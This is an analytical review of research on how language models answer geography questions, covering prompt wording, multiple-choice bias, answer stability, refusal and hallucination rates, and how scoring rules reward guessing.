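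Decoupes and Guille, who tested models on French towns, state that answering geography questions is the third most common use of language models. Their source is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of a million conversations from a free website where people could try and compare 25 models between April and August 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used a program to sort the prompts from 100,000 of the English conversations into 20 clusters, then asked GPT-4 to summarise each cluster's topic. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that one of the clusters was "Geography/travel inquiries".

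Geography may not be the third most common use, even if this was the third-largest cluster. The cluster combines geography with travel, while programming is spread over five clusters. Geography could rank higher if all programming counted as one use, or lower if all requests for writing help did. The website's users were also trying out models in 2023, many presumably out of curiosity, so their questions may not resemble those of ordinary users in 2026.

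Zheng and colleagues also removed prompts shorter than 32 characters, which may have led them to underestimate the share of questions about geography. "What is the capital of Peru?" has 28 characters and "Where is Putney Bridge?" has 23, so this filter would have removed both.

More recent data do suggest that places are a common subject. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to use a chatbot for tasks they chose themselves, then sorted the 2,155 conversations into 36 topics. Travel and geography were among the nine topics that each made up more than 5% of the conversations. Their shares may be inflated, since planning a trip is an obvious choice for someone who must think of a task and has ten minutes to do it. The participants were also mostly young and well educated, though the researchers note that frequent chatbot users generally are too.

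Weather makes up 1.1% of the prompts in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of chatbot conversations, and 1.4% of all the Bing queries. The two studies grouped their data differently, so the close match may be a coincidence. But people evidently ask chatbots questions that no model could answer from its weights, such as "is the weather nice in margate tomorrow".

Other studies of chatbot use sort conversations by task, which hides the geographic ones. The *Washington Post* categorised 458 queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as Willison describes in *What do people really ask chatbots?*. "Search and other inquiries" made up 17%, which would include many questions about places but also much else. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) groups 37,845 WildChat conversations under headings such as writing and technical help. A request to turn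 a list of sights into an itinerary could count as writing, although a good answer depends on knowing how far apart the sights are.

Chatbot conversations also tend to build on earlier answers. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the median conversation had eight turns, and 57% of the users' messages extended or deepened the previous task. In their opening example, someone preparing for a trip gets a standard checklist, privately notes that it is generic and ignores the conference they are travelling to, and then asks for a more structured plan. A travel plan can combine stable facts, prices that may be out of date and matters of taste, so a traveller may have to check only some parts of it.

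## Do results on templated questions predict the answers users get?

Results on templated questions only partly predict the answers users get. Multiple-choice tests usually make a model look more knowledgeable than it would if a user simply asked the question. Fill-in-the-blank tests can miss facts that the model would give in reply to an ordinary question. Recent models seem less sensitive to exact wording than those of 2023. But no published study seems to have tested the same model on the same geographic facts using both templates and real user queries, so the overall size of the difference is unknown.

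### What templates are good for

Templated questions are easy to produce and check, and they allow controlled comparisons. If two questions differ only in the name of the town, the wording can't explain why a model gets one right and the other wrong. Users' own questions don't allow such comparisons, because people in Ohio and Punjab may ask about different things as well as different places.

Having a program calculate the answers also avoids some human mistakes. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a test of small models on British geography, gives "Paris is west of Berlin" in its introduction as an example of an error that models make, but the claim is true. The paper's scoring program would have marked it correct, because it classes any bearing from 225° to 315° as west, and the bearing from Berlin to Paris is 247°.

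### One distance, asked three ways

One of the Bing queries in the previous section was "how far is it from hartford to new london". A researcher could test the same fact in several forms:

- **Template:** What is the great-circle distance in kilometres between Hartford (United States) and New London (United States)?
- **Multiple choice:** How far is Hartford, Connecticut, from New London, Connecticut? (A) 67 km (B) 290 km (C) 840 km (D) 2,100 km
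- **Natural request:** I land in Hartford at 11 and have to be in New London for a late lunch. Will I make it?

The straight-line distance between Hartford and New London, Connecticut, is about 67 km. With the template, the model has to produce this number itself. It also has to guess the state, since Wisconsin also has a Hartford and a New London, about 120 km apart.

The multiple-choice version is much easier. Connecticut is less than 200 km across, so the fact that both cities are in Connecticut is enough to rule out every wrong answer. Even a random guess has a one in four chance of being right.

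The traveller needs the driving time, which depends on the road distance of roughly 75 km. A model that gave 75 km in reply to the template would be wrong by GPSBench's standard, which allows an error of 5 km at this range. A model that put the straight-line distance at 80 km could still give the traveller sound advice. The natural request therefore requires less numerical precision, but the model has to work out that the road distance is the relevant one.

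*EVGeoQA* (2026), a test about charging electric cars, systematically rewords templated questions. "Find a charging station near a restaurant" becomes "I need to charge my car while having dinner", so the model being tested has to infer what type of place the driver wants. A Qwen model rewrote the questions under rules that included keeping the activity compatible with the charging time. The rewritten questions sound more natural than the templates, but they are probably tidier than what drivers type.

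### Completing a sentence or answering a question

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest geographic example of how wording affects models' answers. It tested twelve open models on 931 pairs of a place and its country, such as Cunter and Switzerland. The models had to complete a sentence ("Cunter is located in"), answer a question, or judge whether a statement was true. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the models and the average for all twelve.

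| Model | Completes the sentence | Answers the question | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, instruction-tuned | 67.9 | 87.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.9 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 85.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51.5 | 31.0 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 15.0 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Average of all twelve | 29.7 | 51.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

Eleven of the twelve models did better at answering questions than at completing sentences. For these models, a test that used only unfinished sentences would have underestimated what a user could get by asking. The exception, Flan-T5-XXL, ranked second at completing sentences and ninth at answering questions, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the form of the prompt.

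BLOOMZ-1.1B answered "false" to nearly every statement. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, it would score about 50% without using any geographic knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also put the name of a wrong country before the question. A model might answer England, for example, when "England." precedes a question about Cunter. Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%, and LLaMA-30B's from 88% to 48%. Users are unlikely to type a question in that form, but they do mention other places earlier in a conversation, so an isolated templated question could overestimate how well such a model would do in a long chat. These results don't show whether the models of 2026 are still this easy to distract.

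All of these forms are templates. They show that the choice of template matters, but not which one comes closest to real use.

### Templates and natural text in 2024

In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested how well 16 early models, including several versions of BERT, filled in a missing word or name in templates and in sentences written by people. For two collections of facts, they had both a template and a matching sentence from Wikipedia. On average, the models ranked the right answer first for 21% of the Wikipedia sentences and 11% of the templates in one collection, and for 9.4% and 2.5% in the other.

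The largest drop the paper reports is 42 percentage points, for BERT-large. The paper's text lists scores of 72% on natural sentences and 30% on templates, but its results table lists 56% on natural sentences, which would make the drop 26 points.

Part of the difference came from templates that suited the models poorly. The lower-scoring collection had one template about when people were born and two about where they were born or died. Both templates about places scored close to zero, even when a right answer anywhere in a model's top ten counted.

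However, the natural sentences were also easier. One omitted a man's birth year but gave the day and month, his birthplace and his work as a singer-songwriter, whereas the template gave only his name. BERT had also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have seen some of the test sentences word for word. The higher scores on natural text are therefore weak evidence that templates underestimate knowledge. Encyclopedia sentences also differ from the questions users type.

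Rankings changed too, though mostly among low-scoring models. Bioformer, a biomedical model, came seventh on one collection's natural sentences and fifteenth on its templates. It got about six of the 6,110 templated questions right (0.1%), so a few lucky guesses could have moved it several places. BERT-large came first on both the natural sentences and the templates in both collections.

### How much depends on finding the right wording?

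In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) wrote 100 templates for each of 41 relations, such as a country and its capital. They also varied the names, which gave them an average of about 260 prompts per fact. This let them separate three measures of recall:

- the average accuracy over all templates
- the accuracy with the best template for each relation
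- the share of facts that a model got right with at least one prompt.

| Model | Average | Best template | Any template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 34% | 71% | 88% |
| The same, after four worked examples | 73% | 77% | 86% |
| Phi-3-small | 43% | 68% | 86% |
| The same, after four worked examples | 66% | 72% | 83% |

According to Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 could produce 88% of the facts but did so only 34% of the time. They conclude that models hold more knowledge than any single template reveals.

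The last column probably overstates what the models know, because a model can guess a fact correctly by chance in 260 attempts. With a 1% chance on each independent attempt, it would be right at least once 93% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, since a model often repeats the same wrong answer, but some of the 88% must be guesses.

The first column may understate the accuracy a user would see. The prompts included the instruction "Predict the [MASK] in each sentence in one word", and without examples Llama 3 replied with a single word only 16% of the time. This version of the model hadn't had instruction tuning, so its failures may have come from not following the instruction rather than from lacking the fact. Adding four examples in the same format more than doubled its average score, even though they contained no information about the fact being tested.

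Users normally ask a question once, in their own words, and can't know which template works best. A model's average accuracy across ordinary wordings is therefore more useful for predicting the answers they get than its accuracy on the best template.

### Wording seems to matter less now

Roberts and colleagues (2023) found that changing the prompt could greatly change GPT-4's answers. More recent research suggests that scoring methods caused some of the apparent sensitivity to wording in other tests. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with twelve different sets of instructions. With rigid automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve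 versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

They also had people check a sample of 50 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For 88% of these, GPT-4.1-mini was either right with all twelve versions or wrong with all twelve. This figure counts questions the model always gets wrong as perfect agreement, which makes it less reassuring on a test as hard as SimpleQA. On difficult science questions, the figure for Gemma 2 was only 52%.

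*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models chose answers to questions in five different wordings, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across wordings was at most 5.2 percentage points. The models also ranked in the same order with every wording.

Badly written templates explain some of the older disagreement. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) covers relations such as people's birthplaces and the locations of companies' headquarters. The largest Llama model gave matching answers to two templates 77% of the time when neither had a known fault, 62% when one did and 39% when both did.

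None of these studies tested the kind of change in the Hartford example. Hua and colleagues deliberately kept the content of each question the same and varied the instructions around it. A model may answer equally well whether or not a prompt says "answer briefly" and still do poorly when a traveller's question doesn't mention distance.

### Hints in the answer format

The format of the answer can matter far more than the phrasing of the question. In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) turned the same facts about people's births and deaths into questions in several formats. Of the questions it answered, ChatGPT got 77% right as true/false questions, 51–64% as multiple choice, and 2–20% when it had to supply the answer. For the true/false questions, it made almost no difference whether the wording came from a template or another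 model.

Guessing explains only part of this. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among n options. Its score is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

After correcting for guessing, ChatGPT's 77% on true/false questions becomes a k of 54%, and its multiple-choice scores become 34–52%. Both are well above its best score without options, 20%. Recognising a birthplace is easier than recalling it, and partial knowledge is often enough to rule out random alternatives. These formats therefore overstate how often ChatGPT will answer a user's open question correctly.

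*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes earlier research in which models generally beat chance on multiple-choice questions when shown only the options. It isn't clear how, though they may have memorised test questions or worked out the question from the options.

But giving a model answers to choose from can also make it look worse. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on 39,378 questions about 809 British electoral wards. A typical question is "Is Dodworth east of Stockbridge?" The researchers presented the same relations as yes/no questions and as multiple-choice questions with three options.

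| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions correct | 55% | 55% |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 50% | 43% |
| Chose option A | 54% | 57% |
| Correct when the answer was A | 73% | 69% |
| Correct when the answer was C | 26% | 19% |

The correct answer was A in exactly a third of cases, but both models chose A more than half the time. Llama would score three quarters on a test that always listed the correct answer first, and worse than random guessing on one that always listed it last. Shuffling the options prevents either extreme, but it can't show how the model would have answered without any options.

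The test may exaggerate this bias toward the first option. The paper describes its "hard" wrong options as other places with the same relation to the same place. If the question is which ward lies east of Stockbridge, another ward east of Stockbridge would also be correct, and a model that picked it because it came first would lose a point unfairly. Even without these options, though, Llama's accuracy fell from about 75% when the right answer was first to 34% when it was last.

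The paper treats the higher yes/no scores as a sign that multiple choice causes extra difficulty. But random guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions and only 33% on multiple choice, so both models were further above chance on multiple choice. Llama also leaned toward answering "false", accepting just 30% of the true statements. This bias would raise its score on MultiGlobeQA's yes/no questions, since most of the right answers are "false".

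These models are small, and the wards are obscure. A leading model of late 2026 would probably show less bias towards option A, but GeoBenchmark has no results for one.

### Places people ask about

A test that draws places evenly from a database gives a town of 15,000 people the same weight as Tokyo. Suppose a database contains 100 famous places and 900 obscure ones, and a model answers correctly for 90% of the famous places and 20% of the others. The model would score about 27% on this test, but if 70% of users' questions are about the famous places, users would get the right answer about 69% of the time.

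This would make tests such as GPSBench understate the accuracy users get, but people also ask about very small places. One of the Bing queries was "what county is badger mn in?", and Badger, Minnesota, has only a few hundred inhabitants. GPSBench leaves out places that small. Whether such tests understate or overstate accuracy depends on the ratio of questions about famous cities to questions about people's own surroundings. Nobody has measured that ratio for chatbots.

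*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead uses closed-book questions chosen because they reflect widespread user interest. All the answers are in Wikipedia. However, the test includes only questions that were difficult for a set of open models, so scores probably underestimate how well a model would do on everything users ask, even though the topics are realistic.

The best direct comparison of generated and real questions comes from a different task, searching a university faculty's web pages to answer students' questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 questions generated by Google's Gemini Notebook with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The students' questions averaged 7 words, and the generated ones averaged 16. Three pages accounted for 44% of the students' questions that a page could answer, compared with 15% for the generated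 questions.

The search system put the right page in its top five for 82–90% of the generated questions but only 53–55% of the real ones from students. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done just as well on the real ones. About half of the students' questions were left out of this comparison because no single page could answer them.

The generated questions clearly made this system look better than it was, but the result may not apply to what a model remembers about places. A query like "Timetable?" gives a search engine little information, whereas a closed-book model can answer a short question if it has learned the fact. Concentration on a few topics could even help, since models learn most about the places people write about most.

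### When there is no right answer

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's answers when the question leaves the choice to the model. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 the prompt "Name a country, please" 200 times, and it answered Japan 168 times. When they wrote "Please name a country", it most often answered Canada (104 times). GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 replies.

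None of these answers is wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that moving "please" would change the capital GPT-5.1 gives for Peru. The experiment matters more for requests such as holiday recommendations, where millions of people could get the same few suggestions. A factual test can't detect this problem, even if its questions are worded realistically.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to comparing a test with real use. In many countries, city sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest city has about half the population of the largest, the third-largest has about a third, and so on. Models could explain this rule in detail when asked. Janowicz and colleagues then had five models invent an island nation of 60 million people and list its 30 largest cities. In 25 attempts, only two replies, both from GPT-5, mentioned the rule and roughly followed it. In every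 list, the cities' combined population exceeded 60 million, often before the tenth city.

The cities of an invented country can't contain more people than the country does, though their sizes don't have to follow Zipf's law. The models could state a principle but still fail to apply it when a task required it implicitly. A test of direct questions would miss this kind of failure and overestimate how useful the models' knowledge is.

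### A test with real queries

GeoBenchLLM, the test by Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues, might seem to offer the missing comparison because it includes real Bing queries about locations, questions written to test software that turns questions into database queries (GeoQuestions1089), and simple questions based on a database of American geography (GeoQuery). The table shows scores for two Qwen models with separate reasoning turned off and for gpt-oss with it set to low.

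| Questions | Measure | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuestions1089, yes/no | accuracy, higher is better | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GeoQuestions1089, place names | median error, lower is better | 33.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| GeoQuery, place names | median error, lower is better | 12.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Bing location queries | word overlap, higher is better | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

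The smallest model scored best on the Bing queries and the largest scored worst. The smallest model is very unlikely to have the most geographic knowledge, since it got almost none of the coordinates in the same benchmark right.

The measure is a more likely cause. BLEU-1, which researchers developed for judging translations, is essentially the share of words in a reply that also appear in a reference answer. If the reference answer for Badger is "Roseau County", the correct reply "Badger is a city in Roseau County, Minnesota" scores only 0.25, because two of its eight words match. The wrong answer "Marshall County" scores 0.5. A model that answers in full sentences will therefore score badly even when its answers are correct.

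The human-written questions have problems too. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues re-examined parts of GeoQuestions1089 and found inconsistent phrasing and missing context. Without examples in the prompt, two older models usually answered fewer than 15% of the dataset's "how many" questions correctly, even when any answer within 20% of the right number counted. Unclear questions may have caused some of those failures, so human-written questions aren't necessarily a better test.

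### The comparison nobody has made

Even if every row of that table used the same measure, comparing the rows couldn't show the effect of realistic wording, because the collections cover different places and ask for different facts. If a model got 80% of the Bing queries right and 60% of a set of templated questions, the cause might be the phrasing, or Bing users might have asked about better-known places. Adding more questions to each set wouldn't separate these two explanations.

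A better study would start with real queries that have stable answers, such as the one about Badger, and write a templated question about each fact. The same model would answer both versions several times, without multiple-choice options, and a person or another model would judge whether the answers were correct in meaning.

The researchers would then need to compare the answers fact by fact. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 facts and gets 60 right only when asked with a template and 20 right only when asked with a real query. The templates would then overstate its accuracy on real queries by 4 percentage points. If both counts were 60, the average scores would be identical, even though the result depended on the wording for 12% of the facts.

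## Do models give stable answers and decline when they do not know?

A model can give nearly the same answer to a geographic question a hundred times and be wrong every time, so a stable answer isn't necessarily accurate. Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In one large geography test, the share of questions that models declined but could have answered ranged from 3% to 76%. There is little evidence that they declined the questions they didn't know the answers to.

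### One column, a hundred times

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria. They chose a column because it is a single point, whereas people can disagree about the centre of a park or town.

Repeating a question can separate two kinds of error. *Random error* is the scatter of the answers around their average, and *systematic error* is the offset between that average and the true position.

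| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of the average answer | 214 m north, 39 m east | 316 m north, 2–3 m east |
| Scatter from north to south (standard deviation) | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Scatter from east to west | 32 m | 15 m |
| Typical error of a single answer | 268 m | 317 m |

The typical error in the last row combines the two kinds:

$$\text{error}^2 = \text{offset}^2 + \text{scatter}^2$$

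GPT-4o's answers have a total offset of 218 m and a total scatter of 156 m, which combine to an error of 268 m. Averaging n independent answers divides the scatter by √n but does not change the offset, so the average of all 100 answers still misses the column by 218 m for GPT-4o and 316 m for Gemini. Averaging removes about a fifth of GPT-4o's error and almost none of Gemini's.

Gemini's answers agreed with one another far better than GPT-4o's did, yet they were further from the column. Comparing the two models also wouldn't have exposed the problem, because their average positions are only about 110 m apart, which is less than the distance from either one to the column.

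Abbasi and colleagues suspect that famous landmarks north of the column, such as the Golden Roof, biased the answers towards them. Gemini's average position is less than 100 m from the Golden Roof. But the result comes from one monument in one city, so it is weak evidence about the cause and doesn't show how large the offset would be elsewhere.

The prompt asked for six decimal places, which imply a precision of about 10 cm. With errors of around 300 m, only the first two decimals meant much, so the answers looked far more exact than they were.

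### Asking five times across Austria

The researchers also asked for the elevation of 840 points on a 10 km grid over Austria. They asked five times for each point and took the median answer. GPT-4o's estimates were still too low by 114 m on average, and Gemini's by 44 m.

Errors at individual points could be much larger than those averages, and some exceeded 1,000 m. The standard deviation of the errors was 344 m for GPT-4o and 394 m for Gemini, so Gemini's typical error was larger even though its overall bias was smaller. Adding 114 m to each of GPT-4o's estimates would only reduce its typical error from about 362 m to 344 m, because the estimates were too high in some places and too low in others.

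Some of this error probably comes from the comparison. The models had to give the elevation of an exact point, but Abbasi and colleagues compared their answers with the median elevation at a resolution of 10 km. In the Alps, an area of that size can contain both a valley floor and a summit more than 1,000 m above it, so even a model with perfect knowledge would have shown large errors there.

In the last task, the models had to identify which of Austria's nine federal states each point was in. The researchers again asked five times and took the most frequent answer. GPT-4o was right for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. GPT-4o correctly identified only 47% of the points in the state of Salzburg, compared with 88% for Gemini.

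Taking the most frequent answer helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a model is asked which of two states a point near their border is in, and it answers correctly 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers will then be correct 68% of the time. If the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be correct 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

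### Does agreement predict accuracy?

If a model gives two positions for the same village that are 300 km apart, at least one of them must be 150 km or more from the truth. The spread of a model's answers therefore sets a minimum for its typical error, but close agreement doesn't limit how large the error can be, as Gemini's answers about the column show.

Fulman and colleagues asked GPT-4 eight two-option questions ten times each, such as whether Pittsburgh or New Haven is closer to Philadelphia. It gave the same answer every time to six of them, three correctly and three incorrectly, so asking again would not have revealed those three mistakes. Unanimous answers are presumably right more often in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen half the questions to be misleading.

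MultiGlobeQA, the test by Böckling and colleagues, shows stability of a different kind. They ran most models three times with the temperature at zero, and the standard deviation of each model's closed-book score was at most 0.2 percentage points. The scores themselves were only 12% to 23%. (A stable total also doesn't prove that the individual answers stayed the same.)

A model that has learned nothing about an obscure village may guess differently each time, and that variation would be a useful warning. But a model that always substitutes a better-known place, as GPT-4.1 may have done with Rye, would be consistent and wrong. Neither Abbasi and colleagues nor Böckling and colleagues report how well agreement between repeated answers predicts accuracy from place to place, so we can't tell from their results which is more common. They also didn't ask the models to state their confidence.

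### Bold and cautious models

In MultiGlobeQA, the closest thing to stated confidence is whether a model answers or leaves a blank. The table shows how the nine models responded without any help. The last two columns are shares of all questions.

| Model | Answer rate | Right when it answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.5% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5% | 24.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% |
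| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.1% | 42.8% | 22.7% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51.9% | 28.3% | 14.7% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5% | 29.9% | 15.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41.9% | 44.3% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.9% | 44.8% | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30.1% | 57.4% | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.1% | 51.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B both answer 22.7% of questions correctly, but on 100 questions Gemini would give about 71 wrong answers and Qwen about 30. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-35B also have similar shares of correct answers, but Gemma-3-27B would give about 80 wrong answers and Qwen3.5-35B 13. A score that counts only correct answers doesn't show these differences.

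The cautious models were generally more accurate when they did answer, but this may not mean that they can recognize what they know. Qwen3.5-35B may have been selecting an easy type of question more than places it had learned about, since about 91% of its right answers were to yes/no questions. A program with no geographic knowledge could almost exactly match its record by answering "false" to all 1,378 yes/no questions among the 4,979 and leaving the rest blank. The program would have an answer rate of 28%, be right 61% of the time when it answered, and get 17% of all questions right.

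How often a model declines to answer can also change with its reasoning effort and the language of the question. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its answer rate rose from 24% to 59% of questions. Of that 35-point increase, about 5 points were right answers and about 30 were wrong ones. Among the models tested in all 17 languages, refusal rates for the same questions differed by up to 11 percentage points between languages, while accuracy differed by at most 6.

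Ideally, a model would decline most often on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Böckling and colleagues compared how often each model refused 14 types of question with how hard each type was when models had the facts and could run code. All nine models refused the harder types more often, but the rank correlations ranged from −0.65 to almost zero (−0.02). This comparison shows whether models avoid difficult calculations, such as finding the code of a grid cell, but reveals little about whether they decline questions about towns that rarely appear in their training data.

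### Questions with a false premise

MultiGlobeQA also includes 3,589 questions that rest on a false premise, such as a request for the nearest lighthouse in a district that has none. A model can handle these questions by declining or returning an empty result.

Böckling and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish 657 false-premise questions from 355 answerable ones made from the same templates. They ran all nine models without retrieval, with and without reasoning, for a total of 18 combinations. In 14 of these, the model refused answerable questions more often than it rejected false premises. A model that declined at random would decline both sets equally often, so most models did no better than chance, and often worse.

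Rejecting a false premise from memory is hard, because a model needs nearly complete knowledge of a district to rule out a lighthouse there. Four models did far better when they could search a database. Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-4-31B and the two gpt-oss models rejected 62% to 84% of the false premises and refused only 11% to 27% of the answerable questions. On at least 75% of the false-premise questions, the Qwen models and GLM-4.7-Flash kept searching until they reached their step limit.

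### Guessing in late 2026

MultiGlobeQA's nine models don't include the leading ones of late 2026. For those, there are only general tests of factual knowledge. One is AA-Omniscience, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without tools.

Artificial Analysis uses a hallucination rate to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the right answer. The rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals, among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5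 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These scores come from questions on a broad range of topics, and a model might guess more or less often about places than about other subjects.

A rate of 50% also doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The scores that Artificial Analysis published imply roughly these results on 100 questions:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
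|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 79% of the time when it answered, compared with 96% for Argon. But Claude gave 17 right answers that Argon didn't. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Argon's rate was 15% on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added others, and revised ambiguous ones. On the new version, Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%.

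A low rate is not evidence of knowledge either. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Why guessing pays

Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points and declining earns none. If developers reward answers by the same rule in training, they teach the model to guess. Learning to predict text probably doesn't teach models to decline either, since writers rarely state that they don't know where a village is.

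AA-Omniscience has a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and, as Artificial Analysis explains, carries no penalty for declining. If p is the chance of being right, a guess is now worth

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

points on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. The guess with a 20% chance would cost 0.6 points.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The rate was higher again, at 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

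The same net score would change the ranking on MultiGlobeQA. Gemini 3 Flash, which tied for first place, would score −48, and only the two most cautious models, Qwen3.5-35B (+4.5) and gpt-oss-120B (+0.7), would score above zero. The program that answers "false" to every yes/no question would still beat them all at +6, because the penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing but doesn't correct for questions that are easy to guess.
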